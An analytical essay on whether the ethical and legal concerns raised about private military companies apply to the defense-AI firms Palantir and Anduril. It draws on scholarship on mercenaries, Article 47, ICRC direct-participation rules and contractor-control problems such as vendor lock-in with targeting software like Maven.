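# What the ethics of private military companies says about Palantir and Anduril

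## What private military companies sell, and what Palantir and Anduril sell

A private military company (PMC) sells military or security services, from combat to training and logistics. Palantir and Anduril are American defense-AI firms, meaning companies whose main military product is data-analysis software, AI or autonomous weapons. Palantir's software helps officers find and choose targets. Anduril builds drones, missiles and the software that connects them to sensors. Neither firm is known for supplying armed men, but both now work so closely with armed forces that several recent writers have asked whether the old concerns about PMCs apply to them.

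Most of those worries come from four books, none of them about defense-AI firms. P.W. Singer's *Corporate Warriors* (2003) was the first account of military services as an industry. Deborah Avant's *The Market for Force* (2005) examines how control over force changes when states buy it on a market. Sarah Percy's *Mercenaries* (2007) traces the long-standing belief that fighting for money, outside legitimate control, is wrong. James Pattison's *The Morality of Private War* (2014) argues that states should generally avoid private military companies because no amount of regulation would solve the deeper problems. How much of this applies to Palantir and Anduril depends first on whether they sell the same sort of thing as those companies.

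### The industry Singer described

Singer's article *Corporate Warriors* (2001), which preceded the book, traced the industry to the end of the Cold War. Armies shrank by more than six million people in the 1990s. That put trained soldiers out of work and surplus weapons on sale, just as the great powers were losing interest in many conflicts abroad. Governments had also come to believe that private firms do most jobs better and more cheaply.

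Another cause Singer gave, and the most relevant to Palantir and Anduril, was that rich countries' weapons had become too complicated to run without civilian specialists. He quoted an expert who thought the US Army would need contractors even near the close fighting to keep its newest systems working, especially its information systems. Private firms had already handled much of the information warfare in NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign and run computer and communications systems at Cheyenne Mountain, the base that coordinates the American nuclear response.

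The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan expanded the private military industry to a new scale. Pattison (2014), in *The Hazards of Going to War for Profit*, put the number of US Defense Department contractors at about 163,000 in Iraq and 117,000 in Afghanistan. Iraq had roughly one contractor for every American soldier, and in Afghanistan the ratio peaked at 1.6. Contractors guarded convoys and buildings, interrogated prisoners, provided intelligence, trained police and moved supplies. Few of them fought. In Iraq, 65.3% of contractor personnel worked in base support and 12.2% in security, according to *Contractors or Robots?* (Calcara 2022). The typical PMC employee is therefore not a hired gun, and a comparison that assumes otherwise will make Palantir look more different from a PMC than it is.

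Singer defined private military companies broadly, as "profit-driven organizations that trade in professional services intricately linked to warfare", and called them "privatized military firms". The services he listed include tactical combat, strategic planning, intelligence gathering and analysis, operational support, troop training and technical assistance.

He then sorted the firms by how near their work comes to the fighting, borrowing the soldiers' phrase "tip of the spear":

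- **Military provider firms** fight, or directly command units in the field. Executive Outcomes, which worked for the government of Sierra Leone, is a classic example. Singer also put Airscan here, a firm offering aerial reconnaissance.
- **Military consulting firms** advise and train. MPRI could call on more than 12,000 former officers. Such a firm may transform a client's army, but the client's own soldiers pull the trigger and bear the final risk in battle.
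- **Military support firms** supply logistics, transport and technical help. Brown & Root, then part of Halliburton, held a $1 billion contract to support US forces in Kosovo.

This does not cover weapons makers. In an abstract also titled *Corporate Warriors*, Singer distinguished the services of war from "the goods of warfare, such as tanks or airplanes". The distinction may matter to a moral argument, though the reasoning here is an inference and not Singer's. A tank maker can do wrong by selling to the wrong buyer, but after delivery the army decides how to use the tank. A service firm's people keep making judgements during the war, and most of the worries about PMCs, from divided loyalties to weak oversight, arise from that continuing involvement.

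### What the two firms sell

Palantir began in 2003 with software for American counterterrorism investigators and later took on commercial customers. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, lists four platforms. Gotham serves defence and intelligence users. Foundry organises an institution's data, and AIP connects large language models to that data. Apollo delivers updates to the other three. Customers mostly subscribe. Reuters' *Palantir FY2025 adjusted income from operations rises 100% to USD 2.25 billion* attributes the revenue to cloud and on-premises subscriptions, which include continuing operations and maintenance, and to professional services.

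Governments supplied 54% of Palantir's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 96% from a year earlier to $2.3 billion, according to *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Sales to American companies ($984 million) exceeded sales to the US government ($953 million) for the first time that quarter.

Palantir's military business rests on a few very large agreements. In July 2025 the U.S. Army merged 75 contracts into one that lets it and other Defense Department agencies buy Palantir's "goods and services as needed" for up to ten years. The contract is capped at $10 billion, but the Army does not have to spend that much. Two months later the Marine Corps announced a service-wide licence for Maven Smart System, Palantir's best-known military product, in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

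Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but formally leaves the decision to a person. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. The software gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and signals intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets. The user picks one, and an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

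Palantir supplies staff along with its software. It tells investors that "we embed with our users", both to solve the customer's problem and to find out what to build next. The industry calls these employees forward-deployed engineers, and they work alongside the customer's staff to adapt and run the software.

Anduril sells more hardware than Palantir. It took in $2.2 billion in 2025, and Jeans and Wang (2026), in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, describe its range as drones, software and missiles. In March 2026 the U.S. Army combined more than 120 separate purchases from Anduril into one contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years. The contract covers software, hardware, computing infrastructure and support services. It centres on Lattice, which Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026) describes as an open platform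 that brings data from scattered sensors into one layer. Fortune (2026) saw the deal as an extension of Palantir's that adds hardware and services to the software and applies them all to a current task, countering drones. Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, reports that Anduril has since announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion.

### Where the products fit

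Singer's article appeared two years before Palantir was founded, so these products can only be placed in his scheme by inference from his definition. Some are easy to place. A forward-deployed engineer who keeps a headquarters' software running provides technical support, as Singer's support firms do. An engineer who helps the staff redesign how they plan strikes is doing something closer to consulting. A drone sold outright is a good, like a tank. The Army illustrated its announcement of the Anduril contract with a photograph of one of its own soldiers preparing an Anduril Ghost X for flight, and in that case Anduril is only the manufacturer.

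The software licence is harder to classify. Singer's list includes intelligence analysis, and Maven plainly does some of it. But Palantir does not deliver finished intelligence, and it stresses that it is not in the business of collecting or selling data. The customer supplies the data, and the customer's analysts use the software. On a strict reading, the licence is therefore a good rather than a service.

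A looser reading has some merit, because the software replaces people. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps needed about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, so the ratio may overstate the software's advantage. Still, an army short of analysts can now buy a software licence, whereas in 2005 it would have hired analysts from a contractor.

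Maven is also hard to place in Singer's "tip of the spear" classification, which ranks firms by their distance from the front. His provider firms include those that directly command and control units in the field, and Maven is software for command and control. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that parts of the process can be automatic up to the point where a person approves the target and the system connects sensor to weapon. MPRI's retired officers were never so closely involved in a strike. By Singer's test, though, Palantir is not a provider, because an officer in the customer's chain of command approves the target. Singer could rank firms by distance because their employees had to be in a particular place to do the work, whereas software can be used in a strike while everyone who wrote it is in another country.

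### Does buying AI mean buying a service?

If the distinction between goods and services matters so much, then so does what happens after the sale. Yiokasti Mouratidi, a doctoral researcher in Sweden and the Netherlands, examines this in *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* (2026). The paper compares technology companies first with PMCs and then with conventional arms makers.

Mouratidi starts from the fact that a machine-learning system draws its rules from the data engineers train it on. Most military systems now in use are "frozen", meaning that they do not learn on the job and engineers update them by hand at intervals. War changes quickly, so a frozen model gets worse unless somebody keeps monitoring it, gathering users' corrections and retraining it. Some governments would like to take over this work after the sale but admit that they lack the expertise, so the company's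 staff routinely stay on inside military structures. Procurement changes too, with armies buying a first workable version and expecting the supplier to keep developing it. Mouratidi concludes that all this is closer to buying a service than a product, and "perhaps" a point where technology companies and PMCs converge.

Palantir's contracts fit the description. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, Palantir includes operations and maintenance services in its subscription and licence agreements to keep the software operable. Apollo is designed to push out upgrades every day, so the software a headquarters runs in June may differ a good deal from what it licensed in January.

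The obvious objection is that if upkeep turns a purchase into a service, then a fighter jet is a service too, and the distinction is useless. Armies have depended on suppliers for upkeep for decades. Calcara notes that armed forces no longer have the skills in-house to maintain and update their most complex weapons, and that manufacturers now stay involved from first design to scrapping. In 2001, Singer wrote that Britain had contracted out its aircraft support units, and he thought the American military would break down if even a modest number of maintenance contractors walked off the job. Mouratidi opens with an older case, in which IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain the US military's data-processing equipment.

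Under Singer's scheme, the jet is a good and the maintenance contract is a support service, and one company may sell both. The same split works for much of what Palantir does. It works less well for retraining, and this seems to be the part of Mouratidi's argument that still holds. A mechanic mostly restores a jet to a known specification, while an engineer who retrains a target-recognition model changes which objects it will mark as targets. Aircraft also get upgrades that alter what they can do, as Calcara's word "update" implies, so the difference is one of degree. But retraining affects the judgement that matters most in a strike, and the supplier's staff revisit that judgement repeatedly during the war.

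Singer describes how Ethiopia, during its war with Eritrea in the late 1990s, leased a small but complete air force from the Russian manufacturer Sukhoi, with Su-27 fighters, pilots and ground staff. Sukhoi would have been an arms maker if it had only sold the jets, but sending pilots made it a private force, and some observers suspected that force of holding back in the fighting. To tell whether a firm is acting as an arms maker or a private force, one therefore has to look at whose people do the work under each contract, rather than at the firm's general character.

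Palantir's usual arrangement resembles the Sukhoi lease without the pilots. Palantir supplies the software and some of the support staff, and soldiers operate it. Anduril would be doing what Sukhoi did if it leased out drones with its own operators. Singer's treatment of Airscan suggests this would be true even if the drones flew only unarmed reconnaissance.

An autonomous drone blurs the line between selling military skills and selling hardware, because some of the pilot's skill is built into it. Singer said that the firms he studied sell military skills, and a drone's buyer gets such skill without any company employee taking part. That alone should not make Anduril a PMC. A guided missile also does what a bomb-aimer once did, and nobody calls its maker a mercenary. The case for calling Anduril a PMC gets stronger only where the company keeps revising the drone's behaviour after delivery,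 which is again Mouratidi's point.

### PMCs that own the machines

Software firms are gradually moving towards services, and some PMCs are buying technology. In *From Drones to Data* (2025), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Joana de Deus Pereira argues that PMCs have moved from supplying manpower to integrating systems and brokering data. Her main example is Vectus Global, the latest company of Blackwater founder Erik Prince, which sells drones, surveillance and logistics as one service. In Ukraine, Prince reportedly looked for drone makers as partners so that he could own and operate surveillance drones and control the data they collected. The plans also included overseeing tax collection and the extraction of natural resources.

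One company and a reported approach to partners are weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry, but they show how similar equipment can fall on either side of Singer's line. When Anduril sells a drone, the army owns it and flies it. Vectus would keep the drone and sell the flying, much as Sukhoi did. De Deus Pereira thinks who fires now matters less than who owns the system that makes the shot possible. That looks right for Vectus. The state usually owns the hardware Anduril makes, but who owns the software is less clear. Calcara adds that automation may replace contractors in some of the less central security jobs, which would make defense-AI firms competitors of PMCs more than their successors.

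### A different kind of business

The two kinds of company differ more in their economics than in their products. The private military industry Singer described needed little capital and was easy to enter. A new firm could buy equipment on the open arms market, often at bargain prices, and hire former soldiers at two to ten times their army pay. Many companies kept no standing force, only a database of people to call. The firms numbered in the high hundreds. They had begun to consolidate, but the largest was worth about $20 billion.

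Palantir describes its own market in nearly opposite terms. It tells investors that high installation costs, long sales cycles and a high risk of failure keep smaller rivals out, and that it seeks such projects for that reason. Gerut puts Palantir's market value at $430 billion. Anduril raised $5 billion in a single round in May 2026, and an employee share sale in October valued it at about $90 billion. Money on this scale brings pressure to meet investors' expectations, which the small firms Singer described hardly faced.

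In practice, a government can replace a PMC more easily than it can replace Palantir or Anduril. A client who fell out with a PMC in the 1990s could look for another that employed similar ex-soldiers. The Army has said that the Anduril contract will not replace competition on future programmes. But it also values the contract for data connections that already reach hundreds of military systems, and a competitor would have to rebuild those connections to offer the same thing.

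## Whether the firms are mercenaries in custom or law

"Mercenary" is both a moral accusation and a legal category, and the two do not cover the same people. Percy's *Mercenaries* (2007) argues that a shared belief, the anti-mercenary norm, has restricted states' use of private force from medieval Europe to the Iraq war. The norm condemns mercenaries for using force outside legitimate control and for fighting for money instead of a common cause.

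*United States, PMSCs and the State Monopoly on Violence* (Krahmann, 2013) summarises Percy's history, in which medieval hired soldiers were considered legitimate as long as they worked for the king or his vassals. Italian states tied the condottieri, captains of hired companies, to themselves with citizenship and land. By the seventeenth century, German military entrepreneurs such as Wallenstein raised troops only under a sovereign. States still replaced hired soldiers with citizen armies in the nineteenth century, and Percy thinks only the norm against mercenaries can explain the change. Percy also credits the norm with the disappearance of combat companies such as Executive Outcomes and Sandline, and with the rise of an industry that mostly avoids fighting. This history suggests that a firm under proper control can still face the objection that it works for money.

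In an article also titled *Mercenaries* (2007), Percy argues that the law against mercenaries is weak because the old norm against them is strong. The states that drafted the law in the 1970s and 1980s wanted a definition that captured what they found wrong with mercenaries and covered nobody else. They therefore included the fighter's motive, which is very hard to prove. They were also too committed to the principle to make the adjustments that would have closed the loopholes. Percy considers other explanations, including that states did not care, that they left the loopholes on purpose, and that the powerful Western states took no interest. If Percy is right, showing that Palantir's staff fall outside the legal definition does little to show that they are acceptable under the norm.

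### The six conditions of Article 47

The main legal definition of a mercenary is in Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. *Art. 47 of Protocol I*, as reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists six conditions, and a person must meet all of them to be a mercenary. Under the article, a mercenary has no right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war.

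This section applies the article to two hypothetical Americans. One is a Palantir engineer at a foreign army's headquarters, in a war the United States has not joined. The other works for Anduril in the United States, on drones that American forces are using in a war the United States is fighting. The article predates both companies, so the answers below are inferences from its wording.

| Condition | Palantir engineer abroad | Anduril employee at home |
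|---|---|---|
| Specially recruited to fight in an armed conflict | Fails: the job is to run software | Fails: the job is to develop drones |
| Takes a direct part in hostilities | Arguable | Fails for ordinary design and production |
| Acts essentially for private gain, on a warring party's promise of far more than its comparable soldiers earn | Doubtful and hard to prove | Doubtful and hard to prove |
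| Is neither a national of a warring party nor a resident of territory it controls | Met | Fails |
| Is not a member of a warring party's armed forces | Met | Met |
| Is not on official duty as a soldier of a state outside the war | Met | Met |

The Anduril employee falls far short of the definition of a mercenary. If the drones went to a foreign army instead, the employee would meet the nationality condition but still not the first two.

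The Palantir engineer comes closer to meeting the definition of a mercenary. A software engineer may well earn much more than an officer doing similar work, but the promise of high pay has to come from a warring party or on its behalf, and Palantir pays the salary. An engineer who believes in the customer's cause also falls outside the definition. The first condition, being recruited to fight in a particular conflict, is the hardest to meet, because companies hire engineers to build and maintain software. An engineer might meet it only if Palantir recruited them for a particular war, to help direct strikes.

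The United States is not a party to the protocol, and other law adds little. A 1989 UN convention makes it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, but it keeps most of the protocol's conditions, including recruitment "in order to fight", and only 32 states had joined by 2010. Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, the UN's investigator on mercenaries until 2004, wanted a new definition that would close the loopholes. But his proposal applied to people with military training who sell their services for criminal activity, which does not describe a civilian programmer.

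### When a civilian takes part in the fighting

The second condition, direct participation in hostilities, matters even for people who could never count as mercenaries. It is the legal test for whether a civilian's acts are close enough to the fighting that the civilian loses protection from attack. Civilians lose this protection only while they are participating, but they may also be prosecuted for acts that would be lawful for a soldier.

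The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* sets out three requirements for an act to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step, or form an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Its purpose must be to support one side against the other.

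Most company staff do not meet the second requirement. Workers in an ammunition factory add to an army's capacity to do harm, but they do not inflict the harm themselves. The ICRC treats weapons research and design the same way, and some of the experts it consulted hesitated only over extreme cases, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. Distance from the front makes no difference. A person who pilots an armed drone from another continent takes a direct part, and so does one who identifies targets or passes tactical intelligence to the attacking force. A developer in the United States therefore has civilian protection because of the kind of work they do, and could lose it if that work changed, even if they stayed at the same desk.

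Mouratidi finds a plausible case against only the forward-deployed engineers, and only on a broad reading of the rules, because keeping existing equipment running may not count as direct participation in hostilities. The law on supplying software is also unsettled. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, records that its experts disagreed about whether a supplier participates directly if it knows its malware will be used in attacks but not against whom. An engineer who maintains targeting software is often in a similar position.

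In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port does not take a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it to an active firing position almost certainly does. By analogy, an engineer who installs a routine update resembles the first driver, and one who repairs the software during an operation so that a strike can go ahead resembles the second. An engineer who tells an officer that the model has marked the wrong vehicle is helping to identify a target, which the ICRC lists as direct participation. Because the test applies to specific acts rather than job titles, the same employee could start and stop participating directly several times in a week.

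The ICRC's guidance also makes it harder to call the engineer a mercenary. It treats a contractor whom a state authorises to take a continuous part in combat as a member of that state's armed forces for the purposes of targeting. If the same reasoning applied to Article 47, the engineer who most clearly met its second condition, taking a direct part in hostilities, would no longer meet its fifth, which excludes members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict.

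### Attacks on company sites

A building can be a lawful target while the people inside it remain civilians. It becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would offer a definite military advantage. Even then, an attacker must weigh the expected civilian deaths against that advantage. A factory making Anduril's drones would probably be a military objective in a war involving the company's customer. A software company's premises are harder to judge, as the 2026 war with Iran showed.

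On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone aimed at something else. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payment services failed. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the strikes the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

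According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the lawfulness of striking a data center depends on whether that particular site was serving a military, or was going to, not on Amazon's share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Nobody has publicly shown that these sites were, and American rules normally keep the Pentagon's data in the United States or on its own bases. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a site is civilian. Iranian state television said that the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role beforehand. Boulanin, an expert interviewed for Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026), thought it very likely that the target was purely civilian and the attack unlawful.

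The law would be less clear if a military had been sharing the servers. In such cases, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a target and do not count the loss of its civilian parts as collateral damage. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count that loss. The disagreement matters to any firm whose military and commercial customers use the same cloud.

On 31 March Iranian state media listed Palantir among the American companies that Iran would target, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. By Just Security's reasoning, Palantir's military contracts would not make one of its offices a lawful target, but running an army's targeting software from that office probably would.

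### Serving the West

Applying the norm's two grounds to Palantir and Anduril again requires inference. The first ground, force outside legitimate control, seems hardly to apply, since both companies work for recognised governments under public contracts and soldiers normally fire the weapons. Wallenstein's troops also had a sovereign, and both companies easily meet that standard. It is harder to say how much control a contract gives a government over software it does not fully understand.

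Palantir has a direct answer to the second ground. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), its chief executive, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, argue that Silicon Valley wastes its talent on consumer products and has an "obligation to participate in the defence of the nation". Karp has described the company's outlook as "consistently pro-Western". Noel Castree of the University of Technology Sydney, who reviewed the book, notes that Palantir works with Ukraine and Israel and does no business with China or Russia. A company interested only in money would presumably sell to anyone who could pay.

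The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, however. A company that sold targeting software to Beijing could hardly expect to keep the Pentagon as a customer, so it would have reason to refuse whether it cared about patriotism or profit. Castree similarly finds it unsurprising that Karp praises national purpose when American government contracts provide so much of the company's income. Palantir would show that it put patriotism ahead of profit only if it gave up a large, lawful contract with a friendly government because the work did not serve the cause.

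The claim to serve a common cause is even harder to sustain when a company sells to several governments. In Anduril's contracts with the US Army and Navy, the cause is the company's own country. A Palantir engineer who supports a foreign army needs a broader cause, and "the West" can cover almost any customer that Washington approves of. Loyalty to the West also gives the engineer no way to choose sides if two Western customers come into conflict. The citizen soldiers who replaced mercenaries in the nineteenth century did not choose their cause from among clients. Palantir's conviction may still be sincere, as it was for many volunteers who fought for other countries. But the company decides for itself which governments share its cause, and it earns money each time it decides that one does.

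### "We only supply the tool"

PMCs faced the same accusation in the 1990s and largely escaped it. *Reframing the Anti-mercenary norm* (Petersohn 2014) traces this to a narrower definition of combat. A mercenary had been anyone who took part in combat for pay, in attack or defence, and the early companies fitted that description. Their advocates argued that a guard who shoots back when ambushed is exercising individual self-defence, not taking part in combat. The United States, Britain and the United Nations accepted this, and the norm against mercenaries stopped applying to most of the industry, even though its guards still carried guns and sometimes used them.

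A defense-AI firm can similarly argue that it only supplies the tool and the customer does the fighting. This argument is stronger than the one about self-defence in one respect, because the norm has never treated arms makers as mercenaries. A firm that passes for an arms maker therefore needs no new exemption, whereas the companies Petersohn describes had to persuade governments to see a familiar activity differently. But the argument depends on the customer's people making the judgements that matter, so it becomes less convincing as the firm's engineers retrain the models or sit beside the officers who choose the targets. It also fits awkwardly with Karp and Zamiska's book, since a company that claims to take part in the nation's defence cannot easily deny involvement in the fighting.

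Governments have hidden combat by describing it as technical help. In *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force*, Petersohn counts eleven contracts for combat between 2013 and 2019. In one, Nigeria hired about 100 men from the company STTEP, who joined night raids against the Islamist group Boko Haram. President Goodluck Jonathan said they were "technicians" there for maintenance and instruction. Palantir's engineers are mostly technicians, so the label fits them far better, but the Nigerian case is a reason to check what people do under a contract before accepting the label.

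The concealment also supports Percy against the view that states never cared about mercenaries, because governments would not bother to hide something that nobody minded. By contrast, the US Army and Marine Corps advertise their agreements with Palantir and Anduril, and neither side seems to expect the anti-mercenary norm to apply. *Mercenarism, norms and market exchange* (White 2018) gives some reason for caution about that. It found that British PMCs selling only non-combat services still had to distance themselves from the mercenary label, and that they and the Foreign Office used a domestic licensing scheme for security firms to make the PMCs look respectable. Palantir's talk of national purpose may have a similar effect.

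### Rules written for armed guards

Two non-binding texts cover some of what mercenary law leaves out. One is the Montreux Document, which seventeen states agreed on in September 2008, a year after Blackwater guards killed 17 civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. More than 50 states now support it. Its first part restates what existing international law requires of states that deal with PMCs, and its second part recommends good practices. Krahmann thinks the second part implicitly treats armed companies as legitimate by telling governments how to manage them.

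*Privatization, Technology, and the Transformation of Global Security* (Shandro, 2024) quotes the document's broad definition of a PMC, which covers businesses that provide military or security services "irrespective of how they describe themselves". Its examples of such services include the "maintenance and operation of weapons systems". Under this definition, Anduril would count as a PMC whenever its staff service drones for an army at war, even if it describes itself as patriotic. Palantir's status depends on whether software that recommends targets is part of a weapons system.

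The Montreux Document is addressed to states. Companies have the International Code of Conduct, which dates from 2010 and binds only those that join. Its 70 provisions cover subjects such as the use of force, detention and incident reporting. An association certifies members and hears complaints, but it cannot compel evidence or impose a binding settlement.

Lubin (2025) objects in *AI Broke the Code* that the code is still written as if the danger came from armed people on the ground. The code's definition of security services includes operational support and intelligence work for armed forces, so it may already cover some of Anduril's business. But Lubin thinks it is largely unclear whether the code covers products that move between civilian, police and military use, and would define security services by their effects. Lubin also wants companies to have duties at the design stage. Under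 the code, companies should take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to break the law, but with AI many of the decisive choices come before anyone uses the product.

Lubin presents Anduril as a sign of how far the PMC industry has changed since Blackwater. This is a little misleading, because Anduril began as a technology company and never supplied guards. But the point about the code does not depend on that history, because rules on when a guard may shoot are of little use to someone checking how an engineer trained a target-recognition model. ICoCA, the code's own association, accepts part of the problem in *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* (2025), which acknowledges that the technologies security companies now use can help militaries make targeting decisions.

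A binding treaty might not reach much further. The UN draft of March 2025, as Lubin describes it, would forbid states to contract out combat, detention and interrogation. Earlier drafts would also have banned contracting out intelligence collection and the transfer of military knowledge, which are much closer to what Palantir's engineers do.

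## Who controls force when a company supplies the software

A government that hires a company also has to get the company to do what the government wants. This is hard because the two have different interests and the government cannot see everything the company does. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, with the government as the principal and the company as the agent. A homeowner who pays a builder by the day has the same problem, because the builder earns more by working slowly and the homeowner cannot tell how long the job should take.

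Singer argued in *Corporate Warriors* that war makes the problem worse. Few clients have experience hiring military firms, contracts often leave the requirements vague, and the confusion of battle hides much of what the firm does. The client's security also depends on decisions the firm makes.

### Singer's contract risks

Poor monitoring lets a firm cheat. Singer reports an allegation that Brown & Root failed to deliver or severely overcharged the US Army on four of its seven obligations in the Balkans. A firm may also do less than its best, to prolong a contract or protect its own equipment. Some observers suspected this of the pilots Ethiopia leased from Sukhoi.

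Another risk is that the firm leaves. In 1994 Sierra Leone was relying on Gurkha Security Guards, a company of mostly Nepalese soldiers, when rebels ambushed and killed its commander. The firm broke its contract and its employees fled the country. The government had no effective military option until it could hire someone else. Industry advocates reply that deserting a client ruins a firm's reputation and loses it future work. Singer thought short-term fears could outweigh this, especially as no international law would punish the firm for leaving.

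A firm can also stay and dominate its client. In a weak state, a PMC may be the strongest armed force in the area. Singer mentions a continuing suspicion that in 1996 Executive Outcomes helped oust the leader of Sierra Leone, whose government had hired it, in favour of a general its executives got on with better.

According to Singer, any of his three types of firm can cheat. Provider and support firms can also hold back or walk away, and only provider firms, the ones that fight, can take over. Consulting firms carry the fewest of these risks, presumably because the client's own soldiers still do the fighting.

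### Avant's three kinds of control

In *The Market for Force*, Avant (2005) asked whether buying force on a market weakens control over it, and found that people who disagreed about this often meant different things by "control". Eliot Cohen thought private firms would help the American military use civilian information technology and manage with fewer troops, which is a claim about functional control, or whether force works effectively. Ken Silverstein feared that companies would carry out policies the government could not carry out itself, which is a claim about political control, or who decides on the use of force. Cohen and Silverstein could both be right, because their claims are about different kinds of control. Avant's third kind, social control, concerns whether the use of force fits wider values, such as human rights.

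Avant finds that markets sometimes improve and sometimes weaken functional and social control, but always redistribute power over force. Some of that power moves between people within the government, and some moves outside it. Strong states can manage the risks best but have the most to lose. Weak states may gain the most, but they are the least able to make a company serve the public. Avant also insists on comparing private force with the available alternatives, not with an ideal. For Maven, the fair comparison is with a much larger staff of human analysts, who also make mistakes.

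Avant's chapter *Market mechanisms and the diffusion of control over force* argues that states that buy from companies control force partly as customers, and that markets work differently from a chain of command. A general can order a colonel to stop doing something, and military law punishes disobedience, whereas a customer who dislikes what a company is doing can complain, withhold payment or buy elsewhere. The customer's power can be considerable, but it depends on the contract and on whether another company can do the job.

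### An army that rents its targeting

Applying Singer's and Avant's schemes to targeting software takes some inference. Suppose a medium-sized army subscribes to a platform like Maven and uses it for all its targeting.

The army can see each recommended target, check who approved which strike if the system keeps logs, and test the software on images where it already knows the answer. But unless the contract provides for it, the army may not learn how the vendor trained the model or why the model marked one vehicle and not another. The tests also go out of date whenever the vendor changes the software. Brown & Root's client could at least see whether a camp had been built. An army whose software misses one missile launcher in ten may never find out, because the missed launchers go unreported unless someone else spots them.

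If the vendor withdraws, the effect depends on where the software runs. An army that reaches the platform through the vendor's cloud could lose access the same day. A copy on the army's own servers might run until the licence expired, but nobody would retrain its models.

In *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of “War as a Service”* (2025), Barrett-Taylor and Ford argued that arrangements like this turn licences, subscriptions and software updates into "instruments of control". They wrote that a state cannot dismiss a platform provider as easily as a mercenary when the provider's infrastructure supports everything from tax collection to war. Their essay is mostly conceptual. Its evidence is outages and expired verification keys on commercial platforms, and it includes no case of an army losing a system in wartime. It shows that a vendor could cut an army off, but gives little idea of how likely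 that is.

Palantir seems less likely than Gurkha Security Guards to desert a client suddenly. Singer compared deals with PMCs to games that the parties play only once, but Palantir has a ten-year agreement and many other government customers. If it abandoned one army in the middle of a war, its other customers would start looking for a new supplier.

Trouble is more likely when the subscription is up for renewal. To switch, the army would have to move its data, rebuild the connections to its sensors and weapons, and retrain its staff. It would also need a supplier cleared for secret work, and clearance can take a long time. The Pentagon vetted the AI company Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A vendor that knows this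 can raise its price or add conditions. Singer thought only provider firms could dominate a client because he was thinking of firms with guns. But a software vendor that becomes too expensive to replace can also dominate its client, though more mildly than a firm that could stage a coup.

In Avant's terms, the army probably gains functional control while the subscription lasts. Some political control passes to the vendor, and some to the officials who negotiate with it. Social control could improve or worsen, depending on what limits the contract sets and who enforces them.

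### Shaping what commanders know

A vendor may also influence an officer's decision before the officer makes it. In *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Yilma Makonnen, a graduate student at Georgetown University, argues that older contractors took over actions, such as training troops or moving supplies, whereas firms like Palantir take over some of the work of perceiving and interpreting the battlefield. Makonnen calls this "epistemic delegation" and describes four ways it happens. The platform filters the information that reaches the commander, and it makes some threats look more urgent than others. Outsiders cannot easily find out how it does these things. Over time, the army comes to rely on the platform so heavily that removing it would harm operations.

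Makonnen argues that, as a result, officers may see more of the battlefield while legislators and auditors find it harder to tell how those officers reached a decision. Makonnen grants that software can also keep better records than a scattered paper process, and recommends requiring such records, along with clear rules on who may challenge or override the software's recommendations.

The argument relies on press reports about Palantir in Ukraine, and Makonnen does not identify a strike that would have gone differently without the software. Staff officers have also always filtered information for commanders, so the important question is how much of the filtering the army can check. An officer can redo the calculation when Maven ranks the available weapons, but when a model identifies rocket launchers in thousands of images, nobody has time to look through the images it passed over. The term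 "epistemic delegation" therefore fits image recognition much better than weapon ranking.

### Ukraine, its investors' favourite test

Ukraine has depended on private technology more visibly than any other country at war. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues write in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (2025) that Ukraine's forces could not manage essential intelligence tasks when Russia invaded in February 2022, so they accepted help from technology companies. Two years later, at least eighteen American firms were supporting Ukraine's war effort or civilian needs.

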